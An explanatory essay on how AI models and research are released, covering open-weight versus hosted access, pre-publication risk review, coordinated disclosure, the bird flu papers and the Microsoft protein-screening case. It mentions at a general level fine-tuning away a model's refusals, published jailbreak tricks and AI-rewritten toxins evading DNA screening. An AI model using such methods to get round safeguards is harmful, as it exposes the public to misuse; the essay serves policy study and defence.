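# How AI models and research are released: risk assessment before publication, licensed access and selective sharing

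## What can be released and to whom

Releasing an AI model or research finding means giving access to people outside the organisation that produced it. A developer can publish everything, keep everything secret, or choose something in between, such as describing the work in a paper but holding back the code, letting the public use a model through a website without letting anyone copy it, or giving it only to a few chosen organisations. The choice matters because AI is dual-use, meaning it can be used for both beneficial and harmful purposes. For example, a model that finds flaws in software helps both the engineers who repair them and the criminals who exploit them.

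Decisions about releasing finished models overlap with decisions about releasing technical knowledge. A skilled reader can rebuild a model from enough published knowledge, and people can use a published model without most of that knowledge.

### The parts of a model

Developers train a modern AI model by running a program that adjusts a vast set of numbers, called weights, until the model turns inputs, such as questions, into useful outputs. Training a leading model costs hundreds of millions of dollars, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, an expert review of the evidence on AI risks, but anyone who obtains a copy of the weights gets the model without paying that cost. They can run it on their own machines and fine-tune it, which means training it further on new examples to add a skill or change its behaviour. Fine-tuning needs far less data and computing power than the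 original training, whether a hospital is using it to get better medical notes or someone is using it to remove the model's trained refusals.

Besides the weights, a developer can release the code that runs the model, the code that trained it, the training data and the documentation. *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (Solaiman, 2023) sorts what a developer might share by its most obvious use: access to the model itself, material that helps outsiders analyse its risks (evaluation results, information about the data), and material that helps them build a copy (a technical paper, training code, training settings). Solaiman admits that the sorting is loose. The same training data helps an auditor look for bias and helps a rival replicate the model.

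A developer can withhold all of these parts and still reveal a lot by writing about them. *How Does Access Impact Risk?* (Brammer, 2023), a study for the Institute for Security and Technology, a think tank, therefore treats publishing a paper as its own level of access, one step above complete secrecy. A paper proves that a capability is possible, and it may also reveal how the developer trained the model and which settings worked best. Drawing on earlier work by Toby Shevlane and Allan Dafoe, Brammer argues that papers most help readers who can apply the knowledge but could not discover it alone. A novice can do little with such a paper, and a leading laboratory would probably have found the result anyway.

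Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024) point out in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* that a developer must also decide who may have each item and for what purposes, and that these decisions can change over time. One company might offer its weights to university researchers for non-commercial work, a chat website to any adult, and its training data to nobody. Calling such a company "open" or "closed" would leave out these differences.

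### The 2018 report

Much of the current debate goes back to a workshop in Oxford in February 2017, which brought together specialists in AI safety, cybersecurity, drones, autonomous weapons and counterterrorism. A year later, *The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence* (Brundage, Avin and colleagues, 2018) reported the results. It described a research community that shared nearly everything by default, in papers that ranged in detail from a rough outline to working source code. Brundage, Avin and colleagues thought there were good reasons for this norm, since it let researchers build on each other's work, collaborate, and apply theoretical progress in many areas. But sharing every new capability also gives better tools to people who mean harm, which raises the question of whether researchers should delay some findings or never publish them. Computer security offered a precedent, where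 researchers commonly tell a product's maker about a flaw and wait for a repair before disclosing it publicly.

An appendix to the report contains a diagram of the trade-off between openness and the skill needed to reproduce a capability. The least open option is a vague description of an achievement. Pseudocode, an outline of a program's steps that a computer can't run as it stands, is in the middle, and source code, trained models and tutorials are the most open. The more open the release, the less skill a reader needs. According to the accompanying text, sharing less also means that others need more computing power to reproduce the work. These requirements hinder both misuse and honest research. Brundage and colleagues also noticed that people already used options between the marked ones, for instance by publishing an algorithm's code without the settings that make it work well.

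They put forward three arrangements for study, along with a general suggestion to learn from other dual-use fields:

- **Pre-publication risk assessment.** Researchers in sensitive areas would judge what harm a capability could do if it became widely available, and would decide on that basis whether to publish it and in how much detail.
- **Central access licensing.** Customers would use a capability on a provider's machines, under terms and conditions, and would never receive the underlying code. The provider could forbid malicious uses and limit how fast anyone uses the service.
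- **Sharing regimes that favour safety and security.** Sensitive results would go only to people and organisations that meet agreed criteria, such as good information security or a willingness to accept inspections.

The report endorses none of these outright. It also warns that concerns about misuse "should not be used as an excuse" for more secrecy than the danger requires, for instance when a company is really protecting its competitive position. It says that anyone who restricts publication on security grounds should explain the reasons publicly so that others can judge them. The warning was fair. Five years later, *Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models* (Seger et al., 2023) observed that some large laboratories had restricted access to their models because of both competitive concerns and worries about misuse. When both motives favor restriction, outsiders have little way to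 tell how much each contributed to the decision.

Brundage and colleagues also did not expect too much from restriction. They wrote that compliance would be imperfect and that determined, well-funded actors could steal code through espionage. They thought restriction had a better chance of reducing the risk from less capable attackers, but only if combined with other measures such as more secure systems.

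### Six levels of access

The 2018 diagram measures how hard a capability is to reproduce. It leaves out people who use a capability without being able to reproduce it, which is how most people now encounter AI. Solaiman's 2023 gradient accounts for this kind of use. It has six levels of release, and Solaiman placed the generative systems of 2018 to 2022 along them.

| Level | What outsiders get | Example |
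|---|---|---|
| Fully closed | No access; at the extreme, no knowledge that the system exists | Gopher (DeepMind) |
| Gradual or staged | Access that widens over a set period | GPT-2 (OpenAI) |
| Hosted | Use through the developer's own website or app | Midjourney |
| Cloud-based or API | Use through a programming interface (API), sometimes with fine-tuning | GPT-3 (OpenAI) |
| Downloadable | The weights, but not every other component | OPT-175B (Meta) |
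| Fully open | All components, including training data and code | GPT-J (EleutherAI) |

At the hosted and API levels, commonly grouped as "hosted access", the model stays on the provider's servers, so the provider can watch for abuse, limit the number of requests and block users. At levels further down the table, outsiders can audit and study the system more thoroughly, but the developer has less control over how they use it.

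Staged release overlaps with other levels because it concerns timing, and a developer who stages a release, as OpenAI did with GPT-2 in 2019, may pass through several of them. Gating, or selecting who gets access, is a separate choice, and Solaiman notes that a developer can gate a website, an API or a download. Gating works best when the model stays on the provider's servers, because the provider can revoke access. With a download, the developer cannot see whether an approved user passes the file on. Meta offered the weights of LLaMA to approved researchers in February 2023, and Brammer records that they had leaked online about a week later.

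### Open-weight and open-source

An open-weight model is one whose weights anyone can download. The press and many developers call such models "open source", but most of them don't provide everything the term implies. The Open Source Initiative, which maintains the standard definition of open-source software, has also defined open-source AI. Its definition requires that anyone be free to use, study, modify and share the system for any purpose without asking permission. So that people can do this in practice, the developer must supply the weights, the complete code for training and running the system, and enough information about the training data for a skilled person to build a substantially equivalent system. The developer may withhold data it cannot lawfully share, as long as it describes them completely.

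Few well-known models meet this standard. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that Meta's Llama models come with restrictive licence terms and without training code. BLOOM, a multilingual model built in public by over a thousand volunteer researchers, is a borderline case. Solaiman ranks it as fully open because its makers released every component, but the report puts it a step lower because its licence restricts how people may use it.

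An open-weight release passes on most of a model's potential for misuse but only part of the transparency. People who want to misuse a model need its weights and have little use for its training data. Anyone trying to find out why the model is biased, or whether its test scores are inflated because the training data included the test questions, needs information about that data.

### Available and usable

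*Beyond Release* (Solaiman, Bommasani and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes a model's availability from its accessibility, meaning whether people can use it in practice. Someone may be free to download a model but unable to run it. The paper divides accessibility into resourcing (hardware and running costs), technical usability (interfaces, tools and the skill required) and utility (whether the model can do what a given user needs, for example in that user's language).

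Their figures for early 2025 show how large the gap can be. Running Llama 3.1 405B, then among the best open-weight models, on one's own hardware took at least eight specialised processors at about $25,000 each, or $200,000 before the cost of servers. The Chinese model DeepSeek v3 needed about $256,000 worth of processors. ChatGPT's weights were not available, but anyone who could type could use the service. In a 2025 talk, *Access Considerations for Generative AI Systems Beyond Release*, Solaiman cited the man who blew up a Cybertruck outside the Trump hotel in Las Vegas on 1 January 2025 and who had worked on his plans with ChatGPT. A closed model with an easy interface may reach more harmful users than an open one that needs expensive hardware.

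Hardware requirements offer only limited protection, though. Companies rent out processors by the hour, and third parties were already hosting Llama 3.1 405B for about $5 per million tokens (words or fragments of words) of input. Small models trained to imitate DeepSeek's reasoning model could run on a personal computer. In *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026), the safety organisation Concordia AI and the Chinese model developer Z.AI accept that the cost of serving and fine-tuning the largest models concentrates the risk among well-resourced actors. But they add that a single such actor can strip the safeguards from a model and pass the altered version to everyone else.

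### Opening cannot be undone

Most arguments about release rest on the fact that a developer can release a closed model's weights later, but nobody can recall them once they are out. Hosting platforms can delete the files, which stops many casual users, but anyone who has already downloaded a copy can keep it and share it. The host of a closed model can also correct a fault for every user at once, whereas the developer of an open-weight model can only publish a better version and hope that people switch. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (2026), says that the developer permanently gives up the ability to detect and disrupt misuse, improve safeguards as weaknesses appear, control who has access, and withdraw the model. The consequences also spread beyond the country that allowed the release, which is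 why *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) treats the misuse of open-weight models as a matter of shared international interest.

The asymmetry is a reason to settle doubts before release, but it does not show that a developer should keep any particular model closed. Waiting also has drawbacks, and keeping weights secret only works as long as nobody steals them. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* found no confirmed public case of weight theft up to December 2025, but expresses doubt that AI data centres could withstand the best-equipped attackers.

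Permanence also benefits businesses and laboratories, because no provider can alter or take away a model they have downloaded. This matters especially to scientists, because companies regularly retire their hosted models, and nobody can repeat an experiment on a model that has been retired.

Other benefits of openness are tied just as closely to its risks. Because an open-weight model can run on local machines, a hospital or bank can use it without sending confidential records to an AI company, but no AI company sees what a criminal does with it either. Users can modify the weights to adapt a model to a neglected language or to remove its refusals. Kapoor and colleagues trace most of the dispute over openness to a handful of such properties. A developer can therefore seldom remove the risk without losing the benefit. The marginal risk of a release, meaning the risk it adds to what existing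 models and tools already allow, varies from model to model.

Some of the benefits claimed for openness are limited or uncertain. Outside scrutiny is perhaps the best supported, because researchers with the weights can test a developer's claims and study a model's inner workings in ways that hosted access does not permit. But having more examiners makes finding a flaw more likely, not certain, and Seger and colleagues caution against assuming that the benefits of open-source software will carry over intact to advanced AI. The effect on competition is harder to judge. Open weights let small firms build products without training a model from scratch, but developers of open models generally do not see the user feedback that helps their closed rivals improve. The Open Source Initiative's *The AI Era Arcs Toward Openness* (2026) cites figures in which open models account for 20% of usage and only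 4% of revenue. About 200 of the more than two million models on Hugging Face draw nearly half of all downloads there, so many users still depend on the choices of a few developers.

Restriction threatens the spread of power more directly than any other benefit of openness. If only one company hosts a model, that company decides what the model will and will not do for everyone who relies on it, and users elsewhere in the world have little say. Brundage and colleagues proposed central access as a protection against misuse, but acknowledged that concentrating AI services in a few organisations could make misuse by those organisations or their insiders more dangerous. Some participants in the Oxford workshop considered concentrated power the biggest threat from AI.

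## Reviewing research findings before publication

A research paper can help people cause harm even if its authors never release a model. It might explain a cheaper way to train one, a trick for getting past a model's refusals, or a way to defeat a security system with existing AI tools. Pre-publication risk assessment, one of the three arrangements from the 2018 report, can catch such findings before they spread.

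Reviewers have less evidence about the risks of a finding than about the risks of a model. A developer can test a model by asking it to do something harmful, but reviewers of a paper have to guess what readers will do with it. Findings also leak more easily than weights, because anyone who understands an idea can pass it on in conversation.

### Who reviews, and what they ask

Researchers, their employer, a funder or a journal can start a review. Starting early helps because researchers can still change the experiment before the work begins. By the time a journal receives the manuscript, several people know the result, and in AI the researchers have often posted a preprint, a version that anyone can read before peer review.

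In *Publication Policies and Model-Sharing Decisions*, Wasil, Siegmann and colleagues looked at how biology, cybersecurity and nuclear research handle dual-use information. They recommend that AI laboratories set up review boards with members from their safety and security teams. Researchers would fill in a questionnaire about catastrophic risks before the laboratory decided whether to publish a paper or share a model.

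Reviewers all face much the same questions. How much skill, money and equipment would it take to reproduce the result from the paper? Which readers would gain something they don't already have? Can defenders use the information, and how long would they need to act on it? The answers all depend on what is already public. If a competent student could assemble the same method from published tools in a weekend, withholding the paper does little to prevent misuse.

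Publishing and withholding are only the two extremes of what a review can lead to:

| Outcome | What the researchers do | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Publish | Release the full paper, with data and code | Nobody can take it back |
| Delay | Wait until defenders have prepared | Someone else may find the result in the meantime |
| Omit details | Describe the result but leave out what readers would need to repeat it | Honest scientists cannot check it, and skilled attackers may fill the gaps |
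| Share privately | Give the full version to people who meet set criteria | Someone has to vet applicants for as long as the material stays dangerous |
| Withhold | Publish nothing | Defenders elsewhere learn nothing |

Wasil and colleagues also propose that laboratories store sensitive findings in private, time-stamped repositories. The time stamp removes one reason to publish quickly, because researchers can later prove that they had the result first. Like the release of model weights, publication is irreversible, and trying to hide a finding that is already public may only draw attention to it.

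### Whether publication helps attackers or defenders more

Publishing a paper on a dangerous capability informs attackers, but it also shows defenders what to prepare for. Shevlane and Dafoe's *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge* (2020) sets out the conditions that determine which effect is larger.

Attackers gain most from a paper if they can apply the knowledge but would not have discovered it themselves or learned it from each other. Defenders also need to learn something new from the paper and be able to use it. In addition, someone has to put effort into finding a solution, an adequate solution has to exist, and it has to reach everyone exposed at a cost they can bear. If any of these steps fails, publication may favour the attackers, no matter how many defenders read the paper.

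Security specialists usually have good reasons to favour disclosing software flaws. The maker can correct the faulty code and send the correction to millions of machines over the internet. Attackers also often find the same flaw on their own, so secrecy gives weak protection. Shevlane and Dafoe argue that AI researchers borrowed the conclusion that disclosure is best without checking whether the same conditions hold in their own field.

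Outside software, defenders often can't respond quickly to a published discovery. In 2003 the computer scientist Matt Blaze published a way for someone with an ordinary key to one door of a building to work out the master key for all of them. A software update couldn't fix the problem, so owners who wanted to be safe had to replace their locks. Publishing a recipe for a more contagious virus is worse, because the defence may be a vaccine that takes years to develop and distribute. Publishing nuclear weapon designs would give defenders almost nothing they could use, and governments keep the designs secret.

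The weaknesses that AI research reveals vary in how easily they can be fixed. A weakness in a hosted chatbot resembles a software flaw, since the provider can correct it for every user at once. A method for producing convincing fake video exploits the way people judge what they see, which no software update can fix. Detection software may help for a while, but forgers can test their work against it. So Shevlane and Dafoe conclude that AI researchers can't assume disclosure helps defenders more than attackers, and that they should look beyond computer security to other fields for policies.

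They also reject the common excuse that someone else would have published the finding anyway. They are asking what norms a whole research community should follow, so what matters is whether attackers would have got the knowledge from outside that community, not whether another member would have published it.

Their framework sets out what reviewers should estimate, but the estimates are hard to make. Often researchers can only learn whether a defence exists by telling the people who would have to build it. This is a reason to share findings privately before publication, as computer security researchers have done for decades.

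### Coordinated disclosure in computer security

Under coordinated disclosure, a researcher who reports a flaw to a software maker waits to publish it until the maker releases a fix or a set period ends. The CERT Coordination Center, founded at Carnegie Mellon University in 1988 to handle such reports, normally allows 45 days. Project Zero, a Google team that looks for flaws in widely used software, allows 90.

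The deadline matters because a maker who could keep a flaw secret indefinitely would have little reason to hurry. Ashish Arora and colleagues tested this in *An Empirical Analysis of Software Vendors' Patch Release Behavior* (2010), using two large collections of reported flaws. Disclosure made a maker roughly two and a half times as likely to release a patch at any given moment. According to Project Zero's own figures, makers fixed 93% of the 376 flaws it reported under its standard deadline between 2019 and 2021, and the average fix time fell from about 80 days in 2018 to 52 in 2021.

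A patch protects only those who install it. Microsoft corrected the flaw behind the WannaCry attack in March 2017, two months before the attack disabled computers around the world, including many in British hospitals. In Shevlane and Dafoe's terms, the solution existed but had not reached everyone exposed. The procedure also relies on someone being able to fix the problem, and a researcher who discovers that cheap AI can imitate a person's voice has no obvious maker to notify.

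### The bird flu papers and the American rules

The best-known dispute over publishing biology research arose in 2011. Ron Fouchier's team in Rotterdam and Yoshihiro Kawaoka's in Wisconsin had separately altered H5N1 bird flu so that it could spread through the air between ferrets, which catch flu much as people do. H5N1 had killed more than half of the people known to have caught it, but it rarely passed from one person to another. The teams wanted to know whether it could evolve to spread easily between people. They submitted their papers to *Science* and *Nature*.

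In December 2011 the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity, which advises the US government, recommended that the journals print the conclusions but omit the details others would need to repeat the work. Health officials and flu researchers who needed those details would get them privately. But no system existed for deciding who qualified or for sending them the material, and nobody built one in time. Participants at a World Health Organization meeting in February 2012 favoured full publication after a delay. The board then reviewed revised manuscripts and changed its advice, unanimously for Kawaoka's paper and by 12 votes to 6 for Fouchier's. Both papers appeared in full by the end of June.

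The review delayed the papers by some months and removed nothing that readers needed to repeat the experiments. It did affect the field. Flu researchers paused this kind of work for about a year, and the US government issued its first policy on "dual use research of concern" in March 2012. Further policies followed in 2014, 2017 and 2024.

On 20 July, the United States Government (2026) replaced all of the older rules, which started from lists of agents, with a policy that starts from the risk of the research's outcome and relies mainly on control over funding. It bans federal money for "dangerous gain-of-function" research, meaning work that could have serious consequences for society and that makes a biological agent more dangerous in any of seven listed ways, such as spreading more easily or resisting treatment.

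Review now begins before the research starts. The lead scientist has to state in writing whether a proposal meets the definition. If it might, the scientist and a committee of at least five experts at the institution analyse the risks and benefits. If an agency is considering funding the work, they also write a plan to keep it from meeting the definition. An independent national body then advises the agency, normally within 90 days. A scientist whose funded work unexpectedly meets the definition has to stop and report it within 24 hours. An institution can lose up to five years of federal life-science funding for false statements. The national body may also audit up to a quarter of the proposals for which the lead scientist declared no concern.

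The rules on publication are much less strict. A plan may require scientists to alert a journal before they submit a manuscript, and the United States Government suggests that editors "could consider" stricter review than usual for such papers, but they are not obliged to. According to ASPR's *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026), a summary by the federal office for health preparedness, the government does not intend to impede the publication of basic or applied research. Purely computational work is exempt from the ban, even if it uses AI to design new biological agents, unless it involves a foreign country, institution or person on the government's list of concern. A White House group will monitor such work.

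Scientists disagree about the policy. The American Society for Microbiology objects that its broad definitions will impede work on infectious disease threats, according to *Feds shut down ‘dangerous’ gain-of-function research, tighten oversight of foreign collaboration*, a report from CIDRAP, the University of Minnesota's infectious disease centre. The society's strategy chief would rather the government invested in safe facilities and training. SEJ's *New U.S. Rules On Risky Pathogen Research Draw Mixed Reviews* (2026) reports that even some people who want tighter rules fear that vague wording will make it harder to tell which studies the government will support.

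The policy gave agencies until mid-November 2026 to issue guidance and institutions until mid-January 2027 to set up their committees. Until these are in place, a 2025 executive order continues to suspend federally funded work that might qualify. It is too early to judge the policy by its results. But fifteen years after the bird flu dispute, American officials have put most of their effort into deciding which experiments to fund and have largely left editors to decide what to publish.

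### What AI conferences have tried

AI researchers publish mainly through conferences, so conferences have been the obvious place to ask about misuse. In 2020 NeurIPS, one of the largest, required every paper to include a broader impact statement covering both harms and benefits. Reviewers could also refer papers to ethics specialists. The organisers rejected four of more than 9,000 submissions on ethical grounds.

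For *AI Ethics Statements* (2022), Carolyn Ashurst and colleagues collected the broader impact statements from all the accepted NeurIPS papers. Authors wrote more readily about benefits than about harms. Ashurst and colleagues attributed this partly to unclear guidance and weak incentives, since researchers had little to gain from detailing how their work might hurt people. Priyanka Nanayakkara and colleagues read a sample closely for *Unpacking the Expressed Consequences of AI Research in Broader Impact Statements* (2021) and found that authors differed widely in how specific they were and how much uncertainty they admitted. NeurIPS replaced the compulsory statement with a checklist in 2021.

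The exercise may have made some authors think harder about their next project, though this effect is difficult to measure. It was a weak way to control what reaches the public, because authors wrote the statement after finishing the work, and a conference that rejects a paper can't withdraw the preprint.

In *Managing the Risks of AI Research* (2021), the Partnership on AI, a non-profit that brings together companies, universities and civil society groups, advised research leaders to review possible consequences early in a project and to credit researchers who identify harmful ones. It asked conferences and journals to consider in peer review how papers address such consequences, and to set up a separate process for papers that carry particular risks. These recommendations were voluntary, and no body enforced them.

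### A test case in protein design

The fullest recent example of a review came from a team at Microsoft, which used both the patching methods of computer security and the private sharing that had failed in the bird flu case.

A protein is a chain of amino acids, and their sequence largely determines the shape it folds into and therefore what it does. Scientists who want to test a new protein usually order the DNA that encodes it from a specialised company. The company screens the order, mostly by checking whether the sequence resembles that of a known toxin or a protein from a dangerous virus. AI design tools undermine this check because they can propose a very different sequence that should fold into nearly the same shape. The Microsoft team called this paraphrasing.

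In the autumn of 2023, Eric Horvitz, Microsoft's chief scientific officer, was preparing a case study for a workshop on AI and biosecurity. He asked his colleague Bruce Wittmann whether freely available tools could rewrite a toxin so that screening software would miss it. Wittmann generated thousands of versions of the poison ricin on a computer. Horvitz told a Microsoft Research podcast that two large DNA suppliers, Twist Bioscience and Integrated DNA Technologies, ran the sequences through their screening software, which did not flag them.

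The team handled the discovery like a software flaw. They told a few trusted contacts, including White House officials, and worked with the suppliers on a repair. Wittmann recalls that the major screening platforms had a patch within a week or two. To find out whether the patch worked for anything besides ricin, the team expanded the test to 72 proteins, 62 of them toxins and 10 from viruses. *When AI Meets Biology*, Horvitz's account for Microsoft Research, puts the confidential phase at ten months. In about July 2024 the team described the weakness to the members of the International Gene Synthesis Consortium, an industry group of more than 40 companies and organisations, and told them where to get the updated software.

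WBHM's *AI designs for dangerous DNA can slip past biosecurity measures, study shows* reports that the updated software still missed a small fraction of the more than 75,000 variants the researchers generated.

Deciding what to publish took far longer than the patch. Wittmann says the team had a first paper within a month, then spent one and a half to two years working out what it could include. They consulted government agencies, biosecurity organisations and policy experts, who disagreed. Some thought nobody could build defences without the information, while others thought the possible consequences were too grave to share it at all. The team submitted a manuscript with the sensitive parts removed and explained why, and the peer reviewers at *Science* asked the team to restore some of them.

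The researchers eventually settled on tiered access. Tessa Alexanian of the International Biosecurity and Biosafety Initiative for Science (IBBIS), a non-profit, said on the Microsoft Research podcast that they asked whether publishing each item would change the risk at all. This let them publish much more than they had in a December 2024 preprint. They held back the rewritten sequences, the record of which sequences the software had caught, and the finished code. Somebody with the right skills could rebuild all of this from open tools, but having it ready-made would save work. The record is more sensitive than the sequences alone because a buyer could use it to order the ones the software had missed.

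Researchers who want the restricted material apply to IBBIS, giving their identity, affiliation and purpose. A committee of biosecurity experts decides, and successful applicants sign an agreement that includes confidentiality terms. Alexanian says the committee means to approve most people with a good reason, and that anyone it turns down gets an explanation and can dispute it. Microsoft paid for an endowment to keep the scheme running indefinitely. The rules allow IBBIS to release material once it is no longer dangerous, and to hand the job to another organisation if it can't continue. *Science* accepted the arrangement and published the paper on 2 October 2025. According to Microsoft Research, no leading journal had formally endorsed such a scheme before.

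This is roughly what the biosecurity board had wanted in 2011, but this time an organisation was willing to run it and had the money and time to work out the rules. The delay was also useful because suppliers were installing better software during the first part of it. The remaining year or more produced a procedure that other teams can copy, but it is harder to say what else it achieved.

Later evidence suggests that the danger was smaller than it first looked. The team had only predicted on a computer that the rewritten proteins would keep their function. Ikonomova, Wittmann and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Experimental Evaluation of AI-Driven Protein Design Risks Using Safe Biological Proxies* by making harmless proteins in a laboratory. They found that current tools could not reliably rewrite a protein so that it both stayed active and evaded screening. Nobody knew this in 2023,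 and reviewers have to judge by what is known at the time, but the result is a reason not to treat a computer prediction as a working weapon.

The team then tried a harder version of the attack, in which a buyer orders a gene in short pieces and assembles them later. In *The limits of sequence-based biosecurity screening tools*, Wittmann, Wheeler and colleagues (2026) cut the DNA for 5,505 rewritten and original proteins into about 700,000 fragments and ran them through four patched screening tools. Two tools reliably detected fragments as short as 50 DNA letters without further changes, and the other two did better after upgrades. Performance fell for fragments that had little in common with the natural sequence, and the researchers expect the current approach to fail if design tools become able to make working proteins that look nothing like known ones.

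The team again placed the sensitive data with IBBIS, and the paper came out only nine months after the first. This shows that the arrangement can work a second time, although the team was using a system it had designed itself. A better test would be whether unconnected researchers can get the data and find a weakness the original team missed.

### Misjudgement, dissent and commercial secrecy

One objection to all such reviews is that nobody can foresee how others will use a finding. The record gives this some support, since the biosecurity board reversed itself within four months and the experts whom the Microsoft team consulted could not agree. But in both cases the reviewers were considering a specific and visible danger, and reviewers are likely to do worse with research that has no obvious connection to harm. DeepMind's 2022 "Chinchilla" paper, for example, showed how to balance a model's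 size against the amount of its training data. A reviewer looking for instructions that a criminal could follow would have found none, but Wasil and colleagues think the paper may have increased the number of organisations able to build powerful language models.

Another objection is that review restrains only those who take part. Suppose ten laboratories independently make a discovery that would be better kept private, and each has a one in ten chance of wrongly deciding to publish. The chance that at least one of them publishes is 65%. When anyone can act alone, the least cautious decides for everybody, a problem philosophers call the unilateralist's curse. Laboratories therefore have reason to consult each other, and perhaps to give some weight to others' silence. Other laboratories' freedom to publish also limits what one can achieve by withholding a finding. If rivals are a few months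 behind, the delay is only a few months, though it is much more useful if someone is using it to prepare a defence.

The suspicion that secrecy serves competition is the hardest of these objections to answer. Publishing can also serve a laboratory's commercial interests, and Wasil and colleagues note that it helps attract investment and talented staff. But they also describe a shift towards publishing less. Demis Hassabis, the head of DeepMind, told *TIME* that the industry's habit of publishing openly might have to end, and Anthropic said in 2023 that it rarely published work on capabilities because it did not want to speed up AI progress.

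In April 2025 the *Financial Times* reported, from interviews with current and former researchers, that Google DeepMind had made its internal vetting stricter and now held back "strategic" papers on generative AI for six months. The company replied that its changes preserved its teams' ability to publish. A six-month wait can be a sensible precaution or a way to protect a lead, and one clue is whether defenders are using the time to prepare. DNA suppliers were repairing their software during the Microsoft team's ten months of silence, but defenders can't prepare for a finding if none of them know about it.

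That clue isn't enough to decide every case. A laboratory that withholds a training method to slow a dangerous race has no patch to cite, and it also benefits commercially from withholding the method. Wasil and colleagues accept that concentrating knowledge in a few firms reduces risk only if those firms behave responsibly. Their proposed boards would consist of the laboratory's own employees, who would struggle to reassure outsiders that it is doing so.

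Companies sometimes withhold research without a plausible security reason. One DeepMind employee told the *Financial Times* that the company had blocked publication of work showing that its Gemini model was less capable or less safe than rivals. Publishing such a comparison would give attackers little more than a hint about which model to try, but withholding it deprives customers and regulators of evidence they could use.

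## Testing a model before deciding how to release it

A developer can test a finished model on harmful tasks and score the results, which gives a firmer basis for a release decision than reviewers of a paper have, since they must guess what readers will do with it. But someone still has to choose which tasks represent a real danger, which version of the model to test, what to compare it with and how much risk to accept. Different choices can make the same model look harmless or too dangerous to release.

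### From threat scenario to decision

An assessment starts with a threat scenario, which describes who might misuse the model, for what purpose and by what steps. "Terrorists might use it" is too vague to test. Testers can do more with a scenario about a small group that has no laboratory training and wants to grow a known virus, because they can work out where the group would get stuck and check whether the model would get it past those points.

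In *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management*, a master's project at Tsinghua University, Zhang (2026) argues that developers often describe the attacker vaguely or not at all, which makes their results hard to interpret or compare. Zhang proposes describing attackers by their technical skill, knowledge of the subject, organisation, infrastructure, money and time. These details matter because a model that saves a trained virologist a week may be no use to a beginner. Developers would write this description before testing, much as medical researchers register their plans before a trial, so that they couldn't pick a convenient attacker after seeing the scores.

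Developers also need to decide in advance which test results would change their plans. Many large AI companies have published safety policies that commit them to adding safeguards, limiting access or holding a model back if it reaches a stated level of capability. OpenAI's policy, the Preparedness Framework, rates a model "High" in biology if it could give novices meaningful help in creating a known biological threat, beyond what they could get elsewhere.

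Testers have three main ways to find out how close a model comes to such a threshold. Automated tests put the same questions or tasks to every model, which makes them cheap to repeat. In expert red-teaming, specialists try to get dangerous help from the model by any means they can think of. Uplift trials, which compare people who have the model with people who don't, come closest to measuring what an attacker would gain, but they take longer and cost more. Testers can't let volunteers build a weapon, so they rely heavily on harmless substitute tasks, such as working out why a laboratory procedure failed.

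Finally, the developer compares the results with its threshold and decides how to release the model. If a hosted model gets a worrying score, the developer can strengthen the safeguards and release it anyway. The developer mostly loses that option if it releases the weights openly, so the planned type of release affects what it should test.

### The product or the weights

A hosted model comes with refusals, filters and account monitoring. If the model could plan a cyberattack but these safeguards reliably keep customers from using it that way, the public faces less risk than it would from the model alone. So the developer needs to test the complete product. Testing the model with the safeguards off as well shows how much the product's safety depends on them.

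Anyone who downloads a model's weights can run it without the filters and train away its refusals. Tse and colleagues therefore recommend judging an open-weight model by the most a capable actor could get it to do, including through further training. They describe four kinds of user. Ordinary users rely on published tricks for getting past refusals. Skilled developers can fine-tune a model on one machine with public tools, while professional teams can retrain the whole model and build software around it. Well-resourced actors have expertise, data and computing power comparable to the developer's own. Because the provider of a hosted model can try to exclude some of these people, while anyone can download a public model, Tse and colleagues would set the danger threshold at a lower level of capability for open-weight models than for hosted ones.

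Wallace, Watkins and colleagues at OpenAI point out in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (2025) that the makers of earlier open-weight models, such as Google's Gemma and Meta's Llama 3, estimated possible harm by measuring how often the released version refused unsafe requests. A determined attacker would start by removing those refusals. Tse and colleagues cite evidence that removing safeguards increases dangerous capability more in larger models. A good record of refusals may therefore be most misleading for the most capable models.

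A developer learns more by attacking its own model before anyone else can. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) lists many ways to do this besides fine-tuning, including merging the model with another or cutting parts out of it. Fine-tuning alone can vary in its data, algorithm and length, and trying every combination would be impractical. The field has no standard procedure yet. The testers' results show only the minimum the model can do, because someone with better data or more patience might get more out of it.

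Casper and colleagues know of only one leading open-weight model, OpenAI's gpt-oss, whose developer reported the results of adversarial fine-tuning done before release. *Open-Weight AI Models Require Proportional Evaluation Approaches* (Paskov, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2026), a review for the research organisation RAND, covers 37 families of open-weight models released between January 2025 and April 2026. Only one family met all four of the evaluation standards proposed in the review, and most met none.

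### What a release adds to existing risk

A worst-case test shows what malicious users could do with a model, but they may already have other tools that work just as well. Kapoor and colleagues set out six steps for estimating marginal risk, the risk a model adds beyond that posed by existing tools. They adapted the steps from threat analysis in computer security. One of their two worked examples is the use of AI to find software flaws automatically.

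| Step | What the assessor has to establish | Answer for finding software flaws, early 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Threat | Who would misuse the model, and how | Lone hackers, small groups or state-backed attackers look for flaws they can exploit |
| 2. Existing risk | What harm people can do without open models | Attackers already had automated tools, such as "fuzzers" that feed a program odd inputs until it fails |
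| 3. Existing defences | What already limits the harm | Defenders layer their security, run the same tools and pay people who report flaws |
| 4. Marginal risk | What open models add | The researchers knew of no successful attack of this kind, and hosts of closed models would struggle to tell attackers from honest testers |
| 5. New defences | How easily defenders can adapt | Language models also improve fuzzers and help to analyse malicious software |
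| 6. Uncertainty | What the conclusion assumes | Defenders keep their better access to the best tools and invest in using them, and better models don't shift the balance dramatically |

Kapoor and colleagues concluded that the marginal risk was low. They reached the opposite conclusion about their other example, sexual images of real people made without consent, so any single verdict on open weights would have been wrong about one of the two threats. People could fine-tune an open image model to depict a particular person, and anyone could then use the result without special skill. Many of these models ran on a phone or a laptop, and victims had already been harmed. Stopping the spread of the general models was no longer realistic, but platforms could still act against the versions made to produce such images.

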